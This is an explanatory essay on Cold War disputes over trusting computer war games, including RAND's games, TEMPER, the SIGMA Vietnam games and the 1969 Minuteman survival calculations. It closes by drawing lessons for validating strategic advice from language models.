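# Cold War Disputes over Trusting Computer War Games, and Their Lessons for Validating AI Advisors

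## What a computer war game is, and what it means to validate one

A war game is a simulated conflict in which people, computer programs, or both make decisions for the opposing sides. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a US Naval War College textbook, dates the first one with a serious military purpose to 1824, when a Prussian artillery lieutenant named von Reisswitz built on the chess-like games that officers already played for amusement. From the 1950s until 1991, Cold War governments relied increasingly on computers to run war games. They wanted advice on questions that no experiment could settle, such as whether nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack or who would win a war in Europe, and analysts, auditors and officials argued over when to believe the results. The argument has returned with language models, AI systems that can produce strategic advice in fluent prose.

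A computer war game centres on a model, a set of rules or equations that turns inputs into statements about a war or crisis. A simulation is a run of a model through time. War gamers use "adjudication" to mean deciding the results of the players' moves. When two fleets meet, for example, an umpire, a table of odds or a program determines how many ships sink.

### Planning for a war without precedent

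Officers cannot practise their profession in peacetime, as McHugh remarked, and games had long served as a substitute. Planners could compare a game about ordinary war with past campaigns, but they had no such record for nuclear war. The two atomic bombs of 1945 fell on a country that had none, so they gave little idea of what would happen if both sides attacked each other with hundreds. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), which summarizes research by the historian Matthew Connelly and his students, adds that planners had to do their thinking beforehand because they expected events to move too quickly for anyone to think once the war began. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force, called war gaming "a substitute for experimentation", since nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories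 to see what happened.

Speed also made the older kind of estimate inadequate. An intelligence officer might report that an attack would destroy 80 percent of the enemy's bombers and 90 percent of his bomber bases. In *Developments in Air Targeting*, a 1958 article for the CIA's in-house journal, Adams pointed out that such figures don't show whether the bombers had already taken off. Depending on the timing, the enemy might have delivered none of his nuclear weapons or all of them. To find out, analysts had to follow both sides' attacks hour by hour, because each attack reduced the other side's strength.

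Funding also depended on the results. According to the Wilson Quarterly, most early war games suggested that Soviet missiles would destroy America's bombers on the ground. In 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which owned the bombers, won responsibility for the national nuclear war plan. Its computer simulations then indicated new weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for more bombers. Those weaknesses may have been real, but outsiders had no experiment they could use to check.

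### Four ways to work out a war

"War game" covers several different activities, and the evidence that would justify trusting one may be useless for another. In the RAND survey *Models, Simulations, and Games*, Shubik and Brewer (1972) sorted 132 models and games in use at the Pentagon into four classes.

In a free-form game, human teams play governments or commands within a scenario, and human referees decide the outcomes. If a computer is used, it keeps records. Shubik and Brewer thought this class of game was the hardest to control and the most likely to produce new insights.

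A man-machine game keeps the human players but gives some of the work to a computer, which may act as umpire. In the Naval War College's Navy Electronic Warfare Simulator, a large installation of this kind, officers commanded imaginary ships and aircraft, and a damage computer helped assess the effects of their weapons. McHugh wrote that in some games the director could reverse an electronic evaluation or add new forces if that served the purpose of the exercise.

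A machine simulation has no human players. People write the plans and rules beforehand, and the program then uses them to simulate both sides of the war. The Pentagon had hundreds of these simulations by 1972, most of them for evaluating weapons and the size and make-up of forces.

An analytic calculation often gives the end state of a war, frequently as a single number, without tracing the war's course. Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each missile silo, and each warhead has an independent 50 percent chance of destroying it. The chance that a silo survives is 0.5 × 0.5, so the defender can expect to keep a quarter of the silos. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it leaves out whether the defender would have launched the missiles before the warheads arrived. Shubik and Brewer warned that the factors analysts omit to keep a problem tractable, above all human behavior, may be decisive.

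### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s, two RAND divisions each built a game about the superpower conflict and called it the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from the archives.

The mathematicians' version came first, in 1954. Helmer and his colleagues hoped for an instrument that could test strategies, which required fixed rules and results that others could reproduce. The players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. They could trade, form alliances, organize sabotage and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. Experts were to use their judgment only while the designers wrote the rules. During play, Helmer said, a participant acts as "something like an analogue computer", receiving stimuli and returning decisions. A table fixed the effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance. In one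 row, the attack destroyed 50 percent of the target country's capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military strength.

The players used these weapons freely. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union began with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a synthetic Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of imagined time and ended in atomic war.

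RAND's social scientists thought the whole design ridiculous. In their own version, specialists on each region played governments as they judged those governments would behave, while the American team could try any strategy it thought best. Teams had no list of permitted moves. They moved in secret through referees, who could rule out an unreasonable move or leak part of a plan to the other side, and a committee called Nature introduced famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took a month of nearly full-time work and included three senior American diplomats. No round escalated to nuclear war. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they were responsible for decisions in the game.

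Emery explains the difference by saying that realism engaged the players' emotions, and with them their moral intuitions. The record is better evidence that the two games went differently than that realism was the cause. The games also differed in their players, rules and secrecy (the mathematicians played with all the boards in view), and any of these might have made the difference. Emery grants that it is not certain why the first group crossed the nuclear threshold so easily. The absence of nuclear war since then does not show which game was the better guide, because it is consistent both with a game in which nobody ever uses nuclear weapons and with one in which somebody uses them one time in five.

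Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, thought every design faced a trade-off. A realistic game soon overwhelms its players with complexity and becomes hard to repeat, while a game that is easy to repeat is probably too simple. The social scientists raised a different objection, which outlasted the game. They argued that the mathematicians had hidden judgment in the variables rather than eliminating it. Somebody had to decide, for example, that 30 percent of a population would die, but that decision looked like a fact once it was printed in a table.

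### The Air Battle Model

The Air Force's Air Battle Model, the subject of Adams's article, ran without human players. It simulated about three days of strategic air war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The inputs were each side's bases, aircraft, defenses, target lists and attack plans. The program advanced in steps of perhaps fifteen minutes, working out what the American side did in each step and then what the Soviet side did.

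In each step, the program ran five routines: moving groups of aircraft along their routes, calculating losses to fighters and missiles, forming new groups from the planes ready to fly, determining where each bomb fell, and calculating the damage. It settled uncertain events by drawing random numbers, a technique called the Monte Carlo method. If a missile had a 40 percent chance of hitting a bomber, the program drew a number to decide whether it hit. A bomber shot down with its weapon aboard might still cause a nuclear explosion, at a place determined by another draw. Because a single run therefore meant little, analysts had to run the same war many times to see how much the results could vary by chance alone.

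Adams acknowledged that the inputs were "of tenuous validity". The Soviet Union, for example, might have no intercontinental missiles in 1960, or it might have a hundred. He concluded that the results could not show how a war would go, only that one plan would probably do better than another under stated conditions. Even these comparisons can be wrong, because if a program overestimates how well jamming enemy radar works, a plan that depends on jamming will beat one that does not, run after run.

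The Air Force used the model while such doubts remained. About a year later, Johnson reported in *Developments in Air Targeting*, the closing article of the same series, that the model was "in constant use" for evaluating targets, battle plans and strategies, and that its operation had moved from the intelligence staff to the Air Force's Directorate of Plans.

### The artillery shell and the defense of NATO

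Two examples in *Models, Data, And War* (1980) help explain why the Air Battle Model could be so exact and still so hard to believe. In that report, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, critiqued the models behind American defense decisions.

The first example is calculating how far a shell travels when a gun fires it upward at 45 degrees and 412.3 feet per second. In Newton's physics, ignoring air resistance, the range at that angle is the square of the velocity divided by the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. The shell therefore travels 412.3² ÷ 32.2, or about 5,280 feet (one mile). Real gunnery needs corrections for wind, air density and the shape of the shell, but experts agree on how to make them. An independent critic can check the formula without knowing anything about who wrote it, and can then test it by firing the gun.

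The second example is the question "What military forces are needed to defend NATO?" The GAO, borrowing a word from the analyst Ralph Strauch, called this a squishy problem, meaning one with no well-defined mathematical form, so that any model of it rests on judgment. Before computing an answer, analysts have to define victory, which could mean ground held, casualties inflicted or control of certain places, after three days or after a month. They also have to decide whether to assume that France will fight, and whether the forces are meant to win a major war or only to handle a conflict too small to turn nuclear. Two analysts with the same knowledge can settle these points differently, build equally plausible models and reach opposite conclusions, and in the GAO's view nobody can verify or refute either one. This difficulty is easy to miss because the model itself is always sharply defined,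 down to the ammunition each battalion fires, however vague the question.

The GAO wrote that validating such a model would amount to establishing a new scientific law. It wanted officials to use these models to extend their own judgment and never as a source of solutions. This seems right for the question of NATO's defense as a whole, but it is too sweeping for the parts. Most large models mix the two kinds of problem. The Air Battle Model is a clear example, since crews could measure bombing accuracy on a practice range, but the Soviet war plan was a guess. The GAO itself recommended historical research and field trials to give combat models a firmer basis, which makes sense only if evidence can bear on some of what they contain.

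### The terms of the dispute

In 1972 Shubik and Brewer found little or no consensus among professionals on how to judge a computer simulation. Most official standards came in later decades. The current American standard, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), separates three steps that people outside the field tend to treat as one.

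Verification is checking that a program does what its designers intended. For the artillery shell, a programmer would work out a few ranges by hand and confirm that the computer prints the same figures. Validation is checking that a model's output matches the world well enough for a stated use, as when gunners fire real shells and measure where they land. The use matters because a formula that ignores air resistance may be good enough for a physics class but not for an artillery battery. Accreditation is an official decision that a model may be used for a stated purpose. An army might accredit the shell program for only one gun and one type of ammunition. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a computer could have applied the RAND mathematicians' casualty table without error, but the 30 percent figure would have been no better founded.

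Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much the results change. In Adams's hypothetical example, if making the bombers 30 percent faster or slower hardly changes the outcome of the air battle, intelligence officers can stop refining their estimates of bomber speed. Johnson described an officer who cut short arguments over inputs by offering to run the critic's number instead: "You don't like our figure? Give me one of yours." Rerunning the model is a good way to find out whether a disagreement matters, but if the result changes, the rerun can't show whose figure is right. Sensitivity analysis also can't test assumptions that people haven't noticed they are making.

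An out-of-sample test checks a model against events that were not used to build it. An analyst who derived a formula for casualties from the battles of 1944 could apply it unchanged to the battles of 1973 and compare the result with the records. This is harder to pass than a test on the original battles, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit those battles and still fail to predict others. No all-out nuclear exchange had ever taken place, so analysts had no records of one with which to build or test a model.

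### Language models

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Training adjusts a vast number of internal values until the system predicts text well, then steers its replies toward what its developers want. A user can ask how a rival state would respond to a blockade and get an answer, with reasons, within seconds. Predicting that response is as squishy a problem as the defense of NATO, and judgment again enters, through the writings in the training text and the developers' choices about which replies to encourage. A critic of the Air Battle Model could ask for its list of inputs and dispute a missile's kill probability, but a language model has no such list of the assumptions behind its answer about the blockade. Users can still do sensitivity analysis by rewording the prompt or changing a detail and seeing whether the answer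 changes. Out-of-sample tests are harder than they were for a casualty formula, because the training text probably includes accounts of most well-known crises, and a correct "forecast" of one may only be recall.

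## TEMPER and the political war games of the 1960s

RAND's mathematicians had needed players to run their nineteen simplified countries. In the early 1960s Raytheon, an American electronics and weapons company, tried to simulate the whole Cold War on a computer without players. The result was TEMPER, the Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine. Clark Abt conceived the project and was its first director. Raytheon paid for the early work, and the Pentagon then funded the project on behalf of its Joint War Games Agency.

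The same agency also ran games, including the SIGMA games on Vietnam, in which officers and officials played the roles of governments. It therefore had political advice from both a computer program and human experts, and critics in the 1960s doubted both sources.

### A world of 39 nation-groups

Raytheon's *TEMPER Volume II* (1965) explains the theory behind the program. The designers combined data on 117 nations into as many as 39 "nation-groups". They divided the world's land into 13 conflict regions, each with room for one Eastern, one Western and one neutral group. They used numbers to describe each group's size, economy, armed forces, foreign relations and readiness to use force in a crisis.

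The program started from the world of January 1, 1961, and updated these numbers one week at a time, usually for ten simulated years. Each simulated year had 48 weeks, so a full run took 480 cycles. The program covered trade, alliances, bargaining and limited wars, up to the point of general nuclear war. A user could change a starting value, run the program again and look for the effect. Raytheon described this as experimenting on a simplified replica of the world. Helmer had wanted much the same from his game.

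Every nation-group followed the same rule: it compared the world it wanted with the world it perceived, and acted to narrow the gap in the period ahead. In an example with invented numbers, a Western group wants a neutral neighbor's friendship to stand at 70 on a scale of 100 but perceives it at 50. The group might try to reduce this 20-point gap with trade or military aid.

Each part of that subtraction depends on a political theory. The 70 is meaningful only if several countries lumped together share one set of goals and a number can express them. The 50 allows for error, since TEMPER had routines that distorted what a group learned about its opponents, depending on how hostile they were. Acting to narrow the gap in the period ahead assumes that governments want results soon, which poorly describes a government willing to lose ground for years to win in the end. TEMPER also applied the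 same basic rule to all members of the two blocs, so it represented Washington and Hanoi with different numbers but the same way of reasoning.

FORMAP, the routine for military spending, contained similar assumptions in its accounting rules. Once a quarter it looked up a group's military budget and calculated the cost of running its existing forces. If the budget was 100 and the running costs were 90, FORMAP spent the remaining 10 on new forces from a list of those the group wanted. If the budget was 80, the forces shrank. Paying for upkeep before new weapons is a theory about how governments set priorities. Buying from a single list leaves out the rivalry between armed services that had shaped the American nuclear war plan. And because a separate routine set taxes and budgets once a year, a government alarmed in March might have to wait months to raise more money.

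The most damaging assumption was that each nation-group had a united population. Raytheon acknowledged that the model did not directly include internal dissent or subversion, though users could represent them to a limited extent by how they defined the groups. In 1965 the United States was going to war over an insurgency in South Vietnam, and verifying every line of FORMAP would not have made TEMPER any more useful for understanding that conflict.

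### The evaluations of 1966

The Joint War Games Agency asked outsiders to assess its model, TEMPER. In *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, Pool, White and colleagues (1966) examined how far science supported the model's major assumptions and whether those assumptions mattered for managing crises or for American decisions. They also worked through its political equations and routines. They recommended eliminating some routines, combining or modifying others, correcting errors and ambiguities, and simplifying the model's propositions.

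The evaluators' most radical recommendation was to break TEMPER up into a family of partial models that people would use interactively while analyzing a crisis. Time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, had just made this practical. The evaluators called TEMPER "potentially a powerful device" for studying international relations, but they wanted to put people back into a system that Raytheon had designed to run without them. In the 1980s, RAND did the opposite and replaced human teams with programs.

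Partial models are also easier to validate. By 1966, an analyst could have tested TEMPER out of sample by running it forward from January 1961 and comparing the result with the five years that followed. But a poor match would not have shown which of the dozens of routines was at fault, and a good match might have come from errors that cancelled out. A test of a single spending routine against actual defense budgets would have been much easier to interpret.

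Michel Balinski and colleagues at the consulting firm Mathematica finished another review of TEMPER in September 1966. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, a RAND paper on games and forecasting, called it a thorough critique. Brewer also complained that realism had become "a fetish" in many machine simulations, and that TEMPER seemed to have suffered particularly from this. Designers added variables to capture the richness of the world, so the programs needed enormous amounts of data and hardly anyone could follow their logic. The agency lifted its restrictions on the theory volume in January 1972, two years before Brewer's paper.

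Brewer also quoted Ralph Strauch, the analyst of squishy problems, who thought that the worth of an analysis depended less on the method than on the user's skill and judgment. A skilled user, in his view, could draw valuable conclusions even from an inadequate model. If Strauch was right, a large program like TEMPER had a further weakness, because even a skilled user can't correct for assumptions that nobody can find.

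### Levine's case against crisis games

Games with human players avoided the buried equations but had their own problems. In 1964 Robert Levine, a RAND analyst, attacked crisis games, which were free-form games about confrontations between states. His colleagues William Jones and Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, defended them. The three circulated their drafts through RAND's internal mail, and *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones 1991) eventually made the whole exchange public. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post about the papers, Levine reissued them because he felt the issues were still relevant.

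Levine thought that playing out a plausible scenario made it seem probable, because players spent days in one imagined future and no time in the others. He also criticized the games for "ersatz history", meaning scenarios that departed far from actual events, and "ersatz people", since an American official playing a Soviet leader is not much like one. He thought these faults made games a poor source even of hypotheses. He also expected officials to misuse the reports. If they could read a result as a confirmed policy conclusion, he wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read."

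Schelling began his defense by defining a game as having at least two groups that make decisions separately, without knowing each other's plans or having full access to each other's information. He argued that a single analyst, or a team working together, cannot produce the real misunderstandings that arise between such groups. He compared the problem to a drawing with a hidden face. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else. An official who thinks that bombing a bridge sends an obvious warning has the same problem. If the opposing team misses the warning, the official learns that sensible people can miss it.

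One game can show that a warning can fail, but not how often it would fail or whether the real government would miss it too. Schelling therefore made a good case for using games to discover possibilities, but he left Levine's objection to using them as forecasts largely unanswered.

Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that a designer could start from current newspapers and add only future equipment. He thought the Arab-Israeli conflict would probably still exist in 1970, and that Greece and Turkey would probably still be quarrelling over Cyprus. He was right about both, although it is much easier to predict that a quarrel will last than to predict what either side will do about it. Jones claimed only limited confidence for the method and said he could think of worse ones, such as refighting the last war. Two decades later, in *On Free-Form Gaming*, Jones (1985) was just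 as modest, calling such a game "a form of organized approach to the examination of certain problems".

Neither side had much evidence from real crises. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), a RAND study published the same year as the exchange, compared decisions and escalation in games with those in real crises. It drew on only three games and offered "observations and judgments" about them.

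### The SIGMA games

While RAND argued, the Joint War Games Agency was running the games that admirers now cite as proof that the method can predict events. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion of these games, counts ten in the SIGMA series between 1962 and 1967. The first was about Laos, and later ones were about Vietnam. In these free-form games, a control team of experts refereed the moves and wrote the next stage of the scenario.

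The Joint War Games Agency played SIGMA I-64 from April 6 to 9, 1964. The archive's record of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about fifteen players and two moves. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (communist insurgents in the South), and the third China. In September the agency held SIGMA II-64, whose players included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Air Force chief Curtis LeMay, and CIA director John McCone.

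The American teams used limited bombing and the threat of more to try to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South, a strategy officials called graduated pressure. The strategy failed in the games. The historian and general H. R. McMaster, quoted in the blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), writes that the experts playing North Vietnam responded to the bombing by sending large numbers of soldiers south, which drew in American ground troops. In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began a similar, sustained bombing campaign. North Vietnam kept fighting, and by the end of 1967 the United States had roughly half a million troops in Vietnam.

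### Foresight and hindsight

SIGMA II-64 was set to begin in game time on April 12, 1965, and the agency's staff wrote into its scenario that US Marines had landed at Da Nang on February 26, along with wider air operations. The landing was an input to the game, like the missile numbers in the Air Battle Model. The Hoover Institution panel's introduction nevertheless credits the SIGMA games with predicting the landing date, which was ten days before the Marines actually landed.

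*Planning for War*, Nevgloski's history of Marine Corps contingency planning for Vietnam from 1951 to 1965, disputes the common belief that the Marines planned the Da Nang landing in haste. The American team's opening moves in SIGMA II-64 also stayed close to existing contingency plans. If the game and the war followed the same plans, they would look alike whether or not the game could predict anything.

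The troop figure has a different problem. McMaster writes that the game ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops committed. But SIGMA I-64 had only two moves, and the Hoover Institution panel heard that these games usually covered two to four months of imagined time, which is too short for a five-year war. The number may well appear in the records, but it more likely came from somebody's projection than from the teams' moves. It would still be impressive as an expert's estimate from 1964, but it would be evidence about the expert more than about the game.

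Lists of successful predictions also tend to omit the failures. In SIGMA I-64, Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, flew to New York in peasant dress and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. By the end of SIGMA II-64, the American team was planning amphibious landings in North Vietnam and the bombing of targets in China. The real war included none of these. The staff invented some of these events, and others came from the players' choices. Nobody should expect every detail of a game to come true, but a fair score that counts Da Nang as a success must also count these as failures.

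The general conclusion about bombing survives, and the record supporting it is better. Schneider and Ganz (2024) used the games' reports for their article *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* and found much the same result across games with different scenarios, rules and players. The judgments were written down well before the events. In 1962, the team playing the communist side explained that it meant to win "even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. The report on that game warned that American troops, once sent in, would "be there for some time".

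SIGMA I-64 also produced an argument that didn't depend on how the players behaved. The Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day, or six loads for a 2.5-ton truck, so bombing factories and bridges was unlikely to stop the flow. An intelligence analyst could have confirmed or corrected that figure without playing a game.

Even so, the agreement between games is weaker evidence than it looks. The control team decided how well North Vietnam withstood the bombing, so the result depended on what its members already believed. If several control teams shared a false belief, their games would still produce consistent results. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that a RAND study of the Viet Cong, based on about 145 interviews, shaped the 1964 games because several players on the communist side had commissioned it or heard its findings. But the historian Mai Elliott's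 account on the same panel suggests that RAND briefed the Pentagon only after the Gulf of Tonkin clashes of August 1964, too late for the April game.

Schneider and Ganz also quote the director of a 1964 game, who thought North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment then available. The director was referring to the air and commando raids that South Vietnam could carry out, so the quotation is little evidence of what the much larger American air force could achieve.

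That distinction mattered to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to hit North Vietnam hard from the start. Mark Moyar, a military historian on the Hoover panel, objected that the games mostly tested graduated pressure instead. He thought the war came closest to testing the Chiefs' approach in 1972, when full-scale bombing preceded a peace agreement. SIGMA II-64 only partly supports him. The American team in that game mined Haiphong harbor, and the control team credited its aircraft with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the original list, yet the infiltration of the South continued. The American team had escalated in stages, however, and the continued infiltration was again the control team's judgment. The games gave good grounds for doubting graduated pressure but much weaker grounds for rejecting LeMay's alternative.

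According to the Hoover Institution, Schneider advised the audience against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. She values games for what they reveal about the players' beliefs and reasoning. This position is close to Schelling's and is easier to defend than the claim that games can predict events. By this reasoning, SIGMA's apparently correct predictions don't prove that the next game will be right.

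### Why the results changed little

The games did influence some of the people who took part or read the reports. Schneider and Ganz found that both McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, recorded that they had lost confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air strikes on the North when a war game had just "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball was using the game as evidence, as Levine had predicted officials would, and in this case the game's conclusion was correct.

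Others rejected it. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Bundy called the conclusion "too harsh". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, faulted them for putting human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. They had a point about the method, since a different control team might have ruled differently, but their position rested on the same kind of judgment. A calculation of damage can estimate how many factories a bombing campaign will destroy, but not whether losing them will make a government give up a war it has been fighting for decades.

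It is unclear whether the reports reached the president. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a *Los Angeles Times* article (Kempster, 1985), gives a different impression. Its main source was Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who had led a secret study of escalation in 1964 that included a war game. He said that President Johnson had probably read the study's conclusions.

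Robert Johnson's account also suggests why reading them might have made no difference. His committee had doubted from the start that bombing would make North Vietnam give in. The war game, in which the Army's chief of staff made clear that he would not yield if he were in North Vietnam's place, strengthened that doubt. But the committee could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory, and the government would not accept a negotiated settlement that was likely to lead to one. Moyar similarly argued that President Johnson expected a long and bloody war and thought leaving would be worse. For officials who reasoned this way, a forecast that bombing would fail was not enough to decide what to do.

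The next summer's game came too late to inform President Johnson's decision to send more troops. According to the archive's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, mid-level officers and civilians played the game from July 26 to 30, 1965. Johnson had held his main meetings on the decision on July 21 and 22, and he announced it on July 28. The agency had planned a briefing of several hours for senior officials, but they cut it to thirty minutes. The game's director complained about this for three paragraphs in his final report.

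Schneider suspects that the games may have helped the administration put off a debate. She points to William Bundy, a senior official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, who later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. He was describing the planning in general, so his remark is weak evidence about SIGMA. In 1974, Brewer noted another motive that had little to do with forecasting. Busy officials might attend a game as much to size up their colleagues and rivals as to learn about its subject. He observed that their interest was highest soon after a new administration took office and then faded.

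The officials who doubted SIGMA did not apply the same doubts to graduated pressure. Moyar and Elliott both trace that strategy largely to Schelling's theories of bargaining and threats, and Moyar notes that the theorists were thinking of nuclear war, so they had no actual case to learn from. Nobody had validated the strategy for Vietnam either. In SIGMA, a control team had at least judged how the strategy might fare against experts playing the other side, and those experts had not backed down.

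## The 1969 missile-defense hearings: one attack, two calculations

Anyone who disliked the results of the SIGMA games could blame the control team's opinions. In the spring of 1969, two experienced analysts gave the US Senate estimates of the same attack on missile silos that differed by a factor of five, even though such an attack seemed better suited to calculation. It involved no insurgents or allies and might be over in an hour.

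The attack was a Soviet first strike on Minuteman, a force of about 1,000 American nuclear missiles in underground silos. In March, President Richard Nixon had announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system of radars and interceptor missiles. An earlier version, Sentinel, was meant to protect cities, but residents protested against having it nearby. Nixon reassigned the equipment mainly to defending Minuteman, so his administration had to show that Minuteman was in danger.

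Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned strategist who supported Safeguard, estimated that 5 percent of the missiles would survive a strike in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had evaluated weapons for the Pentagon, estimated 25 percent or more. Rathjens compared the two figures in a 1971 letter. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed Safeguard, printed the letter in its newsletter *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971).

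The Pentagon sided with Wohlstetter. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969), a newspaper report in the Press, quoted the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, as saying that possibly "fewer than 100" missiles would survive in 1975. Foster assumed that the Soviet Union would by then have 500 large SS-9 missiles with three warheads each. At the time it had just over 200 and was still experimenting with triple warheads, so all the calculations were about a force that did not yet exist.

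### The survival formula

The core of the calculation fits on one line:

chance that a silo survives = (1 − rp)^n

Here r is the attacking missile's reliability, the chance that its warhead arrives and works, p is the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo, and n is the number of warheads aimed at the silo. Each warhead has a chance rp of destroying the silo, so the silo has a chance 1 − rp of surviving it. If the warheads are independent, the silo's chance of surviving all n is (1 − rp)ⁿ.

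Suppose the Soviet Union aims two warheads at every silo. If rp is 0.6, the survival rate is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, which leaves 160 of 1,000 missiles. If rp is 0.8, the rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, which leaves 40. This one-third increase in rp cuts the number of surviving missiles by three quarters. A senator might reasonably think that 160 missiles would deter an attack without Safeguard and that 40 would not.

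Raising rp that far would not take much. The value of p depends on the warhead's yield (its explosive power), its accuracy and the hardness of the silo (how much blast it can withstand). Accuracy matters most, because the distance at which a blast destroys a silo grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the typical miss raises p as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. For missiles that are 85 percent reliable, reducing the typical miss by about a third raises rp from 0.6 to 0.8 in the usual approximation. In 1969 American analysts had to guess how accurate Soviet warheads would be six years later.

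### The disputed inputs

Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who opposed Safeguard, told the Senate that the calculations differed only in their assumptions about the accuracy of Soviet warheads, the hardness of Minuteman silos and how the Soviets would assign warheads to targets. Rathjens thought the main difference was retargeting, which means noticing that a missile has failed and sending another to the same silo. He later admitted that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviets could replace every failed missile. Wohlstetter had assumed that they could not replace 15 percent of the failures.

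An example with partly invented numbers shows why retargeting mattered. The Pentagon's projection of 420 SS-9s with three warheads each gives 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. If r is 0.8 and p is 0.95, rp is 0.76. Without retargeting, the attacker can aim two warheads at 260 silos and one at each of the other 740, and about 190 missiles survive. With perfect retargeting, the attacker replaces each failure until about one working warhead has reached every silo, and about 50 missiles survive.

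Two defenders of Wohlstetter, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, denied that retargeting explained the dispute. The journal *Operations Research* printed their letter with eighteen others as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Rathjens had used one-megaton warheads, each equal to a million tons of TNT, while the Pentagon's triple warheads were five megatons each. A missile can carry more warheads if they are smaller. Hoeber and McGarvey pointed out that Wohlstetter had also run the attack without retargeting, using the number of one-megaton warheads that American intelligence thought an SS-9 could carry, and had got essentially the same result.

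If each of the 420 missiles carries five warheads instead of three, and rp stays at 0.76, about 50 Minutemen again survive without any retargeting. The smaller warheads would need to be more accurate to keep rp that high. Hoeber and McGarvey were therefore right that Wohlstetter's conclusion did not depend on one tactic, but each way of reaching it required a Soviet capability that nobody had yet observed.

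Estimating whether the Soviets could retarget their missiles also required judgment. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had long advised the government on nuclear forces, agreed that retargeting was possible in principle, but he wrote that the United States had considered it for Minuteman and rejected it, and that the SS-9 might need hours of adjustment before it could attack new targets. If he were planning the Soviet strike, he would instead build enough warheads to send two to every silo. R. Stanley La Vallee, an analyst with no part in the debate, added that a fully automatic system could retarget quickly, but one that required a person's approval would be slower. To decide which design to assume, an analyst had to guess how Soviet commanders would weigh speed against control.

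The survival rate also resolved less of the debate than the attention it received would suggest. Rathjens told the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some time in the 1970s anyway. He mainly objected that Safeguard would then help very little, because it relied on a few large radars that the Soviets could attack first. Garwin argued that Safeguard would be unnecessary against a small Soviet force and useless against a large one, and that the range in between might be narrow. Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the United States could expand its defense as the threat grew. The formula has no term for any of these points, or for the submarines and bombers that could still retaliate if every silo were destroyed.

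### The society's inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses scientific and mathematical methods to study how organizations and equipment perform. The society appointed a committee of six, and in September 1971 its journal published the committee's guidelines for the profession and a 63-page analysis of the ABM debate.

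The analysis harshly criticized Rathjens and two MIT colleagues, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) quotes the analysis's description of their testimony as "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error." The committee faulted the three for charging the cost of all twelve planned Safeguard sites to the defense of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. It also rejected Wiesner's claim that he had used the Pentagon's official kill probability and that Foster had not. The committee praised Wohlstetter's work. It criticized the administration for avoiding the question of how easily the Soviets could counter Safeguard, but gave the subject less than two pages.

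The three MIT scientists had refused to take part. They did not belong to the society, while their chief opponent did, and they warned that the inquiry could look like a revival of McCarthyism. They added that the two sides disagreed even on the facts, some of which were secret. After the report appeared, they issued a 26-page rebuttal. Their supporters at the Federation of American Scientists said that one committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate and had once lost a position of responsibility because of Rathjens. The columnist Joseph Alsop replied that the panel also included opponents of the ABM and that Berger denied holding a grudge. Alsop's attack on the scientists appears in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971).

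The journal's editor, Hugh Miser, defended the procedure. Within a week of receiving Wohlstetter's letter, the society had invited the three to participate, and they refused. Four months before publication, it sent them the draft and offered to print their comments, and they refused again. Miser also noted that the society's own dissenters had not challenged any of the committee's findings.

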